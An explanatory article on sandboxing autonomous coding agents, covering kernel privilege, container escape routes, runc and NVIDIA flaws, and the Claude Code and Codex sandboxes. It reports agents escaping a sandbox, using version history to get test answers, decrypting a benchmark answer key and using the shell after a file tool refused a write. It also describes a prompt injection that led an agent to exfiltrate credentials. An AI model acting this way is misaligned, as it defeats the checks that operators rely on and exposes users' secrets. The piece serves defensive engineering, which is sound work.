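# Isolating Autonomous AI Agents from the Host Operating System

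## What does it mean to separate an agent from its host?

An autonomous agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Many agents can run shell commands, which are typed instructions for operating a computer. These commands run on a machine called the host, whose operating system (such as Linux, macOS or Windows) determines which files, programs and network connections they can reach. Isolating an agent means restricting its commands to a small, chosen part of the host. Operators of shared computers in the 1970s already had to run programs they had no reason to trust, and many of the ideas that engineers now use to isolate agents date from then.

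### What the agent's commands inherit

When a developer starts a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI from a terminal in a project folder, the word "agent" covers three things: the model, the harness and the commands the harness runs. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers. It takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. The harness is an ordinary program on the developer's machine that sends the conversation to the model and executes the actions requested in the reply. The commands are further programs that the harness starts, such as a compiler, a test suite or a script the model has just written. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) presents this process as a short algorithm. In a loop, the harness adds each result to a list of messages and sends the whole list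 back to the model, until the task ends or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps. When an agent deletes a user's files, a command has requested the deletion and the operating system has granted it.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, determines whether such a request succeeds. It controls the hardware, the files and the running programs (processes), and ordinary programs cannot access the disk or the network card directly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the hardware arrangement behind this, and modern processors use more elaborate versions of it. The processor keeps a privileged-state bit, which must be on to change which region of memory each program may use. The supervisor program, which today would be the kernel, runs with the bit on. Other programs run with it off and can turn it on only through an instruction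 that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. A program therefore cannot gain the kernel's powers and keep running its own code.

A system call is a request that enters the kernel in this way. When a process makes a system call to open a file, the kernel compares the file's permissions with the process's user account and either grants access or returns an error. A new process normally takes on the account of the process that started it, so the developer's account passes from the terminal to the harness, then to each command the harness runs, and then to whatever those commands launch. The kernel skips nearly all of these permission checks for root, the administrator account on Unix-like systems. Sudo and setuid programs are deliberate exceptions to inheritance that let an ordinary user run particular programs with root's rights.

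A coding agent started in the usual way does not have root, so it cannot replace system files or read other users' private folders. This offers little protection on a single-user laptop, where the access keys, source code and documents worth stealing or destroying belong to the developer's own account. The agent runs commands with that account's permissions, which *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, treats as a large and often overlooked exposure.

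Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Ring-0 by Default* that agents run "in effect at ring 0", the processor mode in which the kernel runs. A coding agent is actually an ordinary user process, and the analogy is about how it handles text. The user's request, downloaded files and tool output all enter one model, and whatever comes out runs with the user's full authority, so untrusted text is not confined to a lower privilege level. The researchers tested the three coding agents named above, using the same model in each. Under every harness, a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, which often hold access keys. When told to read such a secret, the model printed it in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it masked the secret every time, though nothing in the harness required it to. Sub-agents, which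 an agent starts to handle part of a task, also inherited authority. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

### Where the harm can come from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into three groups by origin. The first is user misuse, which includes carelessness, such as telling the agent to get around an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes, but the company also finds them better at finding ways around restrictions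 that nobody thought to write down. The third is outside attackers, who work through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses.

Prompt injection is an attack peculiar to language models, in which text the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable marker to tell them apart. Pirch and colleagues compare this to a weakness in conventional computers that let attackers smuggle program code into memory meant for data. Operating systems responded by marking regions of memory as non-executable, but Pirch and colleagues say language models have no robust equivalent. NVIDIA's red team calls indirect injection, where the text arrives through content rather than from the user, the primary threat to coding agents. The text may be in a repository, a pull request, a project's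 history, an instruction file the agent loads, or a response from an external tool server.

These categories help in thinking about causes, but real cases do not always fit just one. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the prompt, a user entered it, and a model obeyed it. Anthropic counts the case as prompt injection and notes that a classifier looking for suspicious instructions had nothing to flag, because the instructions came from the user.

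Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft, as would a file restriction that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach. Neither measure depends on knowing whose idea the theft was. If the credentials never enter the agent's environment, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can get them out of it. The main attraction of a boundary is that it works regardless of intent, but for the same reason it also blocks a developer who has a good reason to let the agent use those credentials.

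### Training, permission rules and boundaries

Training and the written instructions that the harness sends with every conversation both work only through the model, so they affect what an agent tends to do. The effect can be strong. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The success rate rose to 5 to 6% after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to earlier failures, so an attacker who can keep trying should expect to get through eventually.

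A permission rule defines what an agent may do. The harness compares each proposed action with the rule, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user for approval (users approved roughly 93% of such requests in Anthropic's usage data). Because ordinary code makes the comparison, the model cannot simply disregard the rule. But the rule covers only actions that pass through that code. The harness can check a command before it starts, but once the command is running as its own process, the harness cannot monitor what it does or what it launches. NVIDIA's red team calls such checks insufficient for this reason.

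Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's file-writing tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that switches off approval prompts, but its shell tool could write to the same place. With a real model choosing the actions and no attacker involved, the file ended up outside the folder in all five runs. In four of them, the model completed its task with another tool after the file tool returned an error.

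A boundary determines what an agent can do. Its mechanism lies outside both the model and the harness's tool checks, usually in the kernel or below it, and applies to every process on the agent's side, no matter how the process started. On macOS, for example, the built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, restricts a process and all its descendants. In the experiment above, restricting the process this way would have stopped the shell as well as the file tool.

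### Strict separation as a testable condition

A boundary can still be weak, so we need a standard to judge it by. Separation is strict if processes on the agent's side can reach only what the host's owner deliberately shared, even if every one of them is hostile and has root there.

The assumption of hostility applies even to a tool that mostly fixes bugs, because of what the tool executes. An agent installs packages, runs their scripts, opens downloaded files and runs code the model has just generated, and any of these may contain something an attacker wrote. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) bases its sandboxing advice on the same rule, that code an agent executes "must always be treated as untrusted", and Pirch and colleagues extend the distrust to the model itself.

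The condition includes root because agents that set up software often need administrator rights in their own environment, and because an attacker who gets in will look for those rights. Some protections no longer hold against an agent or attacker with root. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork runs the agent's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Of the design's six main isolation mechanisms, only two sit outside that kernel and would still work if the agent became root inside the virtual machine, so only those two count toward strict separation.

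By this standard, the agent in the developer's terminal is not separated from the host. It runs under the developer's account on the host's kernel, so if it gains root, it has root on the host. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* recommends giving the agent its own unprivileged account. This is a real improvement, but it protects the host only as long as the agent's processes stay unprivileged.

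For resources to be "deliberately shared", there must be a list of what the agent may access, such as a particular folder or network address, and everything else must be denied. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for basing access control on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a list of permitted things tends to produce a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to leave access open, which nobody notices in normal use.

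Given the list, a tester can take root on the agent's side and try to reach anything that is not on it. One success refutes the claim of separation, but failing to find a way through proves much less. Saltzer and Schroeder called the absence of unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to demonstrate because one must have anticipated every threat. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, discussed the "tiger teams" that then tried to break into military computers. He knew of no team that had failed, but wrote that if one did, the security of the system would still be unknown. Confidence in a boundary therefore has to come partly from testing and partly from how it was built.

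### Reference monitor, confinement and least privilege

Anderson's study supplies the criteria for building this separation. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it. Until then, the usual defence was to put a barrier around the system and clear everyone inside it to the highest level. That offers no protection against a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run his own programs, and a coding agent under an attacker's influence is in the same position.

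Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The study applies these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the supervisor handled input and output for the program with that check suspended, so the check did not cover everything. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor did not help, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

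Li and colleagues grade current defences for agents by the same criteria. Rules in a prompt fail every criterion because the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect. Sandboxes on the host pass every criterion, though the grade for verifiability seems generous. Li and colleagues count a defence as verifiable if people can check its policy in advance. A sandbox policy may be short, but Anderson's requirement was about the mechanism that enforces it. On Linux, that mechanism is usually the whole kernel, which is far larger than the system Anderson rejected.

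His scheme also assumes that the computer can identify every user. An agent that runs under the developer's account violates this assumption, because the kernel treats the agent and the developer as one user even though they may have different aims. A monitor can treat them differently only if the agent's processes have their own identity or environment.

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) addresses leaks that access control cannot prevent. A customer who runs somebody else's program on private data can limit which items it reads, but the program may still leak those items to its owner. An agent could similarly leak data to whoever injects instructions into it. Lampson's simplest sufficient rule, for a program that can keep no memory between calls, was total isolation, under which the program may call no other program. He rejected this as impractical because it would forbid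 even system calls. His workable version lets a confined program call others if each is either confined too or trusted not to leak. For an agent, every helper on the host that answers its requests therefore becomes part of the boundary.

Programs can leak information through channels that were not designed for communication. One program can send a message by varying its load on the machine, and another can read it from the changes in speed. Lampson called these covert channels. He thought that blocking them completely might take too many resources, in which case one could limit how much information they carry. Strict separation restricts access but does not guarantee that nothing leaks through covert channels. It is also weaker than what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete isolation, in which no information or control passes between compartments, so an agent could not receive a task.

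The condition also does not limit how much the owner shares. An owner who shares an entire home folder can lose everything in it even if the boundary works perfectly. Preventing this kind of oversharing requires least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. For conventional software, one can often work out that set beforehand, but this is harder for agents. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agent code on Linux, acknowledges that the owner must fix a static policy before the agent has chosen what to run, although the right policy often depends on information that appears only during the run.

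### What confining the process leaves open

Several papers from 2026 argue that even good separation from the host covers only part of agent security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the most compact reason: a sandbox controls only whether the agent can access information, not what the agent then does with it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed control over information after its release as a separate and more demanding kind of protection, and found few systems that attempted it.

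Li and colleagues reach their version by taking 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looking for a counterpart to each in today's agents. They found no counterpart for 65. Eleven had carried over more or less intact, but only four of those were protections, all at the boundary between agent and host. Inside that boundary, among other gaps, the agent has no privilege levels and no activity log that it cannot rewrite, and putting it in a sandbox adds neither. Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and the researchers' own analysis. They tested 25 mechanisms by experiment and changed two verdicts from "missing" to "degraded", their term for a function that exists but is not reliably enforced.

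Pirch and colleagues provide more direct evidence from sixteen attacks they tried on four OpenClaw-type assistants, which are extensible agents that run on a user's own machine and take requests through messaging services. One of the four, NemoClaw, runs the whole agent inside a container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the host. Four of the five attacks designed to test sandboxing failed against NemoClaw, including those on stored credentials and on the agent's own program files. But an attack in which one person allowed to message the agent obtains another person's data worked on all four assistants. NemoClaw's container did not prevent it because both people's conversations were inside the container.

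*Sandlock* describes a related limit for a single task. Private data, untrusted content and a network connection are dangerous together because an injected instruction can find something valuable and send it away. A legitimate step often needs all three at once, and confining that one process cannot separate them. As a remedy, the paper discusses splitting the work so that the part that reads untrusted content does not also hold the private data and the connection, with a boundary between the parts as well as around the whole.

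## Which escalation routes must the separation close?

A boundary fails when a process on the agent's side gains rights on the host that nobody gave it, or reaches a host resource that nobody shared. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 escape tasks based on documented weaknesses in container systems. It sorts them by the layer at fault: the kernel, the runtime (the software that creates containers) or the orchestration system (software such as Kubernetes that manages containers across many machines). For somebody setting up an agent, sorting the routes by what they depend on is more useful, because that largely determines how to close them. A route can depend on rights that the agent's processes hold, host resources they can reach, or mistakes in the code that enforces the boundary.

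### Rights the agent's processes hold

A setuid program runs with its owner's rights, which are often root's. An agent with an ordinary account can use such a program to become root if the program has a flaw or is designed to grant root's rights, as sudo is. The agent needs only permission to run the program.

Linux divides root's power into about 40 capabilities that can be granted separately, and the kernel checks for the one that a given action needs. One lets a process ignore file permissions, another lets it load code into the kernel, and a third (CAP_SYS_ADMIN) lets it mount file systems and perform many unrelated administrative tasks. A process that can load code into the host's kernel controls the host, even if it has no other capabilities.

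A privileged container has every Linux capability, can use the host's devices and runs without most of the usual restrictions. Developers choose this mode to give a container access to hardware or to run other containers inside it. An agent with root in such a container has nearly the same powers as root on the host, and can use them without exploiting a software flaw.

Containers normally have their own namespaces, but an operator can start a container in the host's namespaces instead. An agent in the host's process namespace can see the host's processes and, if its account has the rights, interfere with them. In the host's network namespace, it can reach services that accept connections only from the machine itself. These services often have weak authentication or none.

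### Host resources within reach

A mount makes a folder from the host appear inside the sandbox or container. The agent can read everything in that folder, whether or not the task needs it, and can change it unless the mount is read-only.

A control socket lets local programs send requests to a service, which carries them out with its own rights. For a container daemon, those rights amount to root on the host. Anthropic documents a less familiar example in Claude Code on WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows. WSL2 starts Windows programs by sending requests to the Windows host through a socket, so a sandboxed Linux command can start them too unless the user has installed an optional filter that blocks such sockets.

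An agent that can read credentials from files, environment variables or network services gains the rights of the account they belong to. That account may be on another machine, where the local kernel cannot restrict what the agent does. Finally, a program outside the boundary may execute or take settings from a file that the agent can write, such as a shell start-up script. Whatever the agent has written there then takes effect with that program's rights.

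### Mistakes in the code that enforces the boundary

On Linux, the kernel enforces nearly all the restrictions on a sandbox or container, so one kernel flaw can disable them all at once. The agent can exploit such a flaw only if its system calls can reach the flawed code. Marchand and colleagues' kernel tasks include flaws in memory handling, the kernel's cache of file contents, and eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel.

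A container runtime commonly runs as root on the host while it prepares a container from an image, a package of files that someone else may have made. A flaw in this preparation can let a malicious image make the runtime act on the host instead of the container.

| Route | What it requires | What the agent gains | What closes it | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setuid programs | A setuid program that the agent can start, with a flaw or generous rules | The program owner's rights, often root's | The no_new_privs flag; removal of setuid programs | Configuration |
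| Excess capabilities | A capability that applies to host resources | The matching part of root's power, sometimes all of it | Dropping every capability the task does not need | Configuration |
| Privileged container | An operator who starts the container in privileged mode | Practically root on the host | A policy that refuses privileged containers | Configuration |
| Shared host namespaces | A container started in the host's process, network or other namespace | A view of host processes or local services, and often influence over them | Separate namespaces for every container | Configuration |
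| Over-broad mounts | A host folder that holds more than the task needs | Access to the extra files | Narrow mounts, read-only where possible | Configuration |
| Control sockets | A reachable socket of a service with greater rights | Whatever the service does on request | Keeping the socket outside; a filter on socket calls | Configuration |
| Reachable credentials | Keys or tokens in files, variables or network services | The rights of the account, possibly on other machines | Keeping credentials outside the boundary | Configuration |
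| Host programs that trust the agent's files | Write access to a file that a program outside later runs or obeys | That program's rights | Denying writes to such files | Configuration |
| Container-runtime flaws | A vulnerable runtime, usually with a malicious image or container set-up | Changes to host files, up to full control of the host | Updating the runtime; user-ID mapping limits some flaws | Patching |
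| Kernel flaws | A flaw in kernel code that the agent can reach | Root on the host or control of its kernel | Updates for known flaws; a separate kernel for unknown ones | Patching, then not sharing the kernel |

### How the Linux controls work

The no_new_privs flag takes effect when a process replaces its current program with a new one, which is when a setuid program would give the process the rights of the program's owner. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set the flag on itself, everything it starts inherits the flag, and no process can remove it. Once the flag is set, setuid bits have no effect and capabilities attached to program files add no privileges, so sudo stops working for the agent.

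The flag does not take away rights that a process already holds. A process with enough privilege can still change its user account directly, and any process can still receive an open file from another one. The flag also protects an account fully only if every process under that account has it. Otherwise an agent could take over one of the developer's processes that lacks the flag and start the setuid program from there. AppArmor and SELinux, which add their own access rules to ordinary Linux permissions, sometimes tighten a program's restrictions when it starts, and the Linux kernel documentation warns that setting the flag beforehand can prevent this.

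Dropping capabilities removes privileges that a process already has. Each process has a permitted set, which holds the capabilities it may use, and a bounding set, which limits what it can acquire when it starts another program. If a launcher empties only the permitted set of a root process, the kernel normally refills it from the bounding set when the process next starts a program. The launcher must therefore remove capabilities from both sets. Root inside a container then owns certain files but can do little else that an ordinary user cannot.

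A seccomp filter limits how much kernel code the agent can reach. It is a small program that the kernel runs at every system call, and it can allow the call, refuse it with an error or end the process. Child processes inherit the filter, and later filters can only add restrictions. A user without root may install one only after setting no_new_privs, because a setuid program could otherwise behave dangerously when the filter makes some of its calls fail. The filter can check the call's number and direct arguments, but not the text in memory that an argument points to. It therefore cannot tell which file a program is trying to open, so another mechanism has to enforce file rules.

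Filters also need maintenance as the kernel changes. Linux's io_uring interface lets a process queue file and network operations in shared memory, and the kernel carries them out without a separate system call for each. A filter that blocks only the ordinary network calls therefore misses network operations in the queue. In OpenAI's *linux-sandbox* (2026), the Linux sandbox code in Codex, the filter for commands that should have no network access has blocked io_uring since February 2026.

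User-ID mapping gives an account one number inside a container and another outside it. Root inside the container can map to an unprivileged, otherwise unused number on the host, and the host checks file permissions against that number. The kernel then stops the agent from changing host files that only real root may change, even if the agent can reach them. But some containers that run without administrator privileges map their root to the developer's own account, so an escaped process can do whatever the developer can.

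Mounting a folder read-only prevents even root from changing its contents, if root lacks the capability to alter mounts. An agent then cannot plant files there for other programs to run, but it can still read any secrets in the folder. It can also connect to a control socket there, because sending a request to a service does not write to the file system.

Blocking kernel-module autoloading keeps unneeded code out of the kernel. Linux stores many drivers, file systems and network protocols as modules and loads them on demand, sometimes because an ordinary program requests a rare protocol. The module then runs in the kernel that every container shares, where the agent could exploit any flaw in it. An administrator can forbid particular modules, or load everything the machine needs at start-up and then disable module loading until the next restart. Disabling module loading may leave newly attached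 hardware without a driver, so it suits dedicated servers better than laptops.

These controls depend on each other, and designs for agents usually combine them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a Kubernetes example in which the agent's code runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities, no way to gain privileges, the default seccomp filter and a read-only system folder. Kubernetes also has a "restricted" policy that refuses privileged containers, host namespaces and direct mounts of host folders, which the paper calls the most direct paths from a compromised container to the host. The paper reports no measurements of how well this combination resists attack. Its example also puts a user-space kernel beneath these settings, on the grounds that one flaw in a shared kernel is enough for an escape.

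### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

User-ID mapping depends on a user namespace, which most Linux distributions let any user create. The creator holds every capability inside the namespace, but only over resources that belong to it, such as a private set of mounts or a private network. Bubblewrap, the small program that Claude Code and Codex use for sandboxing on Linux, relies on this to build a restricted view of the machine without an administrator's help. The older method used a setuid program that runs with root's rights, which is itself one of the escalation routes a sandbox is meant to close.

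The capabilities inside the namespace are limited, but they let a process call kernel code that otherwise only root could call. Administrators used to be the ones calling the code that configures firewalls or mounts unusual file systems, and they had little reason to attack it. Once any user can call it from a private namespace, a flaw there can lead to root on the whole machine. In *Comment 5 for bug 2063976* on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, an AppArmor developer writes that the number of exploit chains involving these namespaces forced the project to start locking them down.

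In October 2023, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced a restriction on unprivileged user namespaces (Loutfi, 2023, *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*). Ubuntu and Debian already had a switch that turned the feature off for everyone, but Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes it as an emergency measure that breaks desktops and container tools. The newer restriction works program by program. AppArmor keeps a profile, or list of rules, for programs with a legitimate need for user namespaces. Under the design for Ubuntu 24.04, a program without a profile cannot use capabilities inside its namespace, according to an AppArmor developer's message quoted in a mailing-list thread on disabling network namespaces (Johansen, 2024, *Linux*).

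This works poorly for programs whose purpose is to start other programs. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* says that Ubuntu's developers at first planned no profile for bubblewrap because a malicious program could launch itself through bubblewrap to get the permission. The security company Qualys later found three ways around the restriction. One kind uses programs that Ubuntu had exempted, including a general-purpose shell present on standard installations. Ubuntu does not class the bypasses as vulnerabilities, because they only restore what most other distributions allow by default. That comparison is fair, but an agent with a shell is well placed to use such a bypass. The restriction protects better against a compromised program that has its own confinement and cannot start a shell.

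By contrast, *GHSA-9493-h29p-rfm2*, a security advisory for the widely used container runtime runc, strongly recommends user namespaces for all containers as one of the best protections against breakouts. The two positions are largely compatible on a server, where a container daemon with root can create the namespace and map the container's accounts while ordinary users remain unable to create their own. The conflict is hard to avoid on a developer's laptop, where the agent's sandbox starts without root. Even there, the sandbox can create its namespace during set-up and then use a seccomp filter to prevent the agent's commands from creating more.

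### What Ubuntu's restriction does to agent sandboxes

Anthropic reports that the default AppArmor policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces that Claude Code's sandbox needs, so the user has to add a profile that allows this. Anthropic states that the profile applies to bubblewrap but not to the commands inside the sandbox, which would answer the objection that any program could get the same permission by running through bubblewrap.

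OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for Codex, also recommends a bubblewrap profile for Ubuntu 24.04 and notes that Ubuntu 25.04 includes one. If the profile fails, the documentation offers the option of turning off the restriction for the whole machine. Another version of *Sandbox* offers only that option. Turning off the restriction lets the agent's sandbox work, but it also restores access to the exposed kernel code for every other program on the machine, including any agent commands that run outside the sandbox.

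A profile can also fail because of where a program is stored. Codex 0.115.0 switched to a bundled copy of bubblewrap, and its sandbox started failing on Ubuntu because the profile covered only the copy in the standard system folder. OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the system's copy. An earlier change made OpenAI's *linux-sandbox* respond to refusals by falling back to Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own file access without a user namespace. The fallback keeps some protection but skips the read-only mounts, so the same product can enforce different boundaries on two machines.

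Software unrelated to agents has the same problem. Chromium's documentation tells people who run developer builds to disable the restriction, either globally or selectively. In 2025, bubblewrap failed for several desktop components in Ubuntu's own installation image. Launchpad's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd* (2025) records that the developers fixed this by turning off the restriction in the live system.

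Some container software disables the restriction automatically. Ubuntu notes that LXD, Canonical's container manager, turns it off completely while running. People now also disagree about a companion setting that stops an unconfined program from moving itself into a more permissive profile. In *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a discussion on the Linux Containers forum, one participant objects that switching off a security feature for one piece of software weakens the whole system. Another replies that only Ubuntu turns this setting on by default, and that it breaks almost every container manager that relies on user namespaces and AppArmor's own namespaces. Operators therefore cannot assume that the restriction is active just because a machine runs a recent Ubuntu, and have to check it after installing container tools.

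### The runc and NVIDIA flaws of 2025 and 2026

Docker, Kubernetes and other platforms use runc to create containers (SecurityWeek), so a flaw in it affects a large share of container sandboxes. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) describes three high-severity flaws that runc's maintainers disclosed in November 2025. In all three, an attacker redirects runc's file operations while it sets up a container, in some cases by exploiting a race condition. The attacker can then write to protected kernel settings and use that access to break out of the container completely or crash the host. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix the flaws.

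The attacks require a container with custom mounts, for example from an untrusted image. Image build files can also specify such mounts, so an agent may meet this requirement by writing a build file that a vulnerable runc on the host then processes.

The maintainers' workarounds overlap. For two of the flaws, either mapping the container's root to an unprivileged account or running as an ordinary user with setuid programs disabled prevents the dangerous writes. AppArmor or SELinux could each have blocked one of these two, but the third flaw lets an attacker bypass their rules, so the maintainers advise against relying on them. Sarai recommends rootless containers against the third flaw because runc itself then runs with reduced rights. LXC is another container system, and LXC's developers consider every container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure and do not count escapes from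 one as security bugs.

*CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes a much milder successor, in which runc follows a misleading link in a malicious image while setting up devices. The attacker can delete host files with one particular name, or create links with fixed names and targets in a host folder. The maintainers rated its severity 3.3 out of 10 and fixed it in versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3. Docker users were safe because Docker places a read-only layer over the part of the image that the attack needs, but Podman and containerd do not. In most cases, user-ID mapping limits the damage to folders that everyone can write to.

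The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the host's graphics processors, has had similar flaws. An agent that trains or tests machine-learning models may need the toolkit, but it adds more host-side code that helps set up containers. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 11 February disclosed a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which an attacker changes something after a program has checked it but before the program uses it. Software updates fixed the flaw.

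NVIDIA disclosed two more flaws in July in another *Security Bulletin* (2025). AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's descriptions. The first flaw was in the code that initialises a container and could let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. The second involved unsafe handling of links in a malicious image and could lead to data tampering or a loss of service. In a notice to firms, the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM listed the fixed versions as Container Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1, the companion software for Kubernetes.

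A flaw of the same class as February's appeared in July 2026. The record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity 8.5 out of 10 and lists code execution, privilege escalation and data tampering as possible effects. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 of the toolkit as the fix and no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards, so operators had to update.

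### Configuration, patches and a separate kernel

Eight of the ten routes in the table exist because somebody granted a right or shared a resource, and the owner can close them without waiting for anyone else. Closing them limits what the agent can do. Without capabilities it cannot configure a network, and without credentials it cannot publish a package. A policy can also check the configuration before a container starts, but it has to cover every way of starting one.

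Operators who rely on packaged software must wait for others to supply patches. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* still listed the runc packages in two of its releases as vulnerable, while its development branch had the fix. Those releases use runc 1.1, a series that runc's maintainers no longer patch, so Debian's developers must adapt the fixes. The delay matters little for a low-severity flaw, but operators must also wait when a flaw is serious. They also have no patch to install before a flaw is disclosed. Two of the 2025 flaws affected all known versions of runc. Sarai writes that the maintainers had publicly discussed one type of attack as a future problem and were still working on a thorough defence when others reported it.

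Undiscovered kernel flaws are the strongest reason not to share the host's kernel with an agent. Filters, dropped capabilities and blocked modules reduce the kernel code an agent can attack, but it must make some system calls to do any work. In a virtual machine, those calls go to the guest's kernel, and an agent that exploits a flaw there gains root only in the guest. To reach the host, it still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a device that the virtual machine shares with the host. The virtual machine also confines an agent that escapes through a runtime flaw, if the runtime is inside the guest too.

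A separate kernel does not close escalation routes that depend on what the owner shares. Marchand and colleagues put each test container inside a virtual machine and hid the target file in the virtual machine, outside the container. While developing the tests, they found four unintended paths to the file. In two of them, the model logged in to the virtual machine with default credentials, without having to break the container. They closed those paths by disabling password logins and replacing the default keys.

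## How well does a sandbox on the user's own operating system separate an agent?

A sandbox built from the host operating system's own features runs an agent's commands directly on the developer's machine, and the host's kernel blocks anything outside a set of limits. The agent can use the project, tools and settings already there, which someone would have to copy into a virtual machine or share with it. Claude Code and Codex both have sandboxes of this kind. By default, sandboxed commands can still read almost everything on the machine, and some parts of each product run outside the sandbox.

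### Seatbelt on macOS

Suppose the model issues a command to run a project's tests. On macOS, Codex starts a system program called sandbox-exec and gives it the test command and a profile, a set of rules that Codex generates from the user's settings. The program applies the profile to itself and then replaces itself with the test command, which cannot remove the rules. Seatbelt, the macOS feature that enforces the profile, checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection. If a test tries to write to the developer's documents folder, the write fails with an error.

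Codex's profile for ordinary work allows writes to the project folder. According to OpenAI, it keeps some subfolders read-only, including .git, which holds the project's version history, and .codex, which holds Codex's settings.

File rules alone are not enough on macOS, because programs can also control one another through messages called Apple Events. A sandboxed command allowed to send them could launch an application outside the sandbox and have it do what the sandbox forbids. Claude Code's macOS sandbox, which also uses Seatbelt, blocks these messages by default. Some login tools need them, but Anthropic warns that allowing them removes the sandbox's control over what code runs.

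### Bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock on Linux

OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes the sequence in which Codex combines several kernel features on Linux. The harness starts a helper program, which looks for bubblewrap among the installed programs. The helper ignores any copy in the current folder because a hostile project could have planted a fake one there.

Bubblewrap then mounts the entire file system read-only, mounts the writable folders over it, and makes protected subfolders such as .git read-only again. It also runs the test command in its own user and process namespaces and, unless the user has allowed network access, in a network namespace with no connection to anything. The command still finds its usual files in their usual places, but the kernel blocks most writes.

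Inside this view, the helper runs a second time. It sets the no_new_privs flag, installs a seccomp filter on network calls and starts the test command. If the user has allowed some destinations, the helper first sets up a bridge to a proxy, a program that forwards permitted connections. The filter stops the command from creating local sockets only after the bridge is set up, because the bridge needs such sockets.

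If a protected folder doesn't exist yet, a command could create it and fill it with its own settings. Codex prevents this by mounting an empty device at the missing path. Claude Code, which also uses bubblewrap on Linux, puts an empty read-only file there and deletes it afterwards. If the session is killed before the file is deleted, Claude Code can no longer save the user's permission choices at that path.

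*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier version of Codex that used Landlock for file access and seccomp for the network instead of bubblewrap. OpenAI says that in an early form of this design, Codex created a new thread within its own process, restricted that thread with Landlock and seccomp, and launched the command from it. Landlock works without namespaces, but its rules grant access to a folder and everything below it, so it is hard to keep one subfolder read-only inside a writable project. Codex now uses Landlock only as a fallback, and only for policies without such exceptions.

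Claude Code's seccomp filter, which blocks local sockets, is optional. Without it, a sandboxed command may be able to reach Docker's control socket if the developer's account can, even when every file rule works as intended.

### Why OpenAI built its own sandbox for Windows

In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give the agent full access. OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why the company did not simply adopt one of the existing Windows tools.

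AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits an app whose developers know in advance what it will need. Nobody can know that for a coding agent, which runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else it picks as it works. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, which Wiesen considers much stronger. OpenAI turned it down for practical reasons, not because of a security fault. Codex is meant to work directly on the user's project with the user's own tools, and Windows Home does not include Windows Sandbox.

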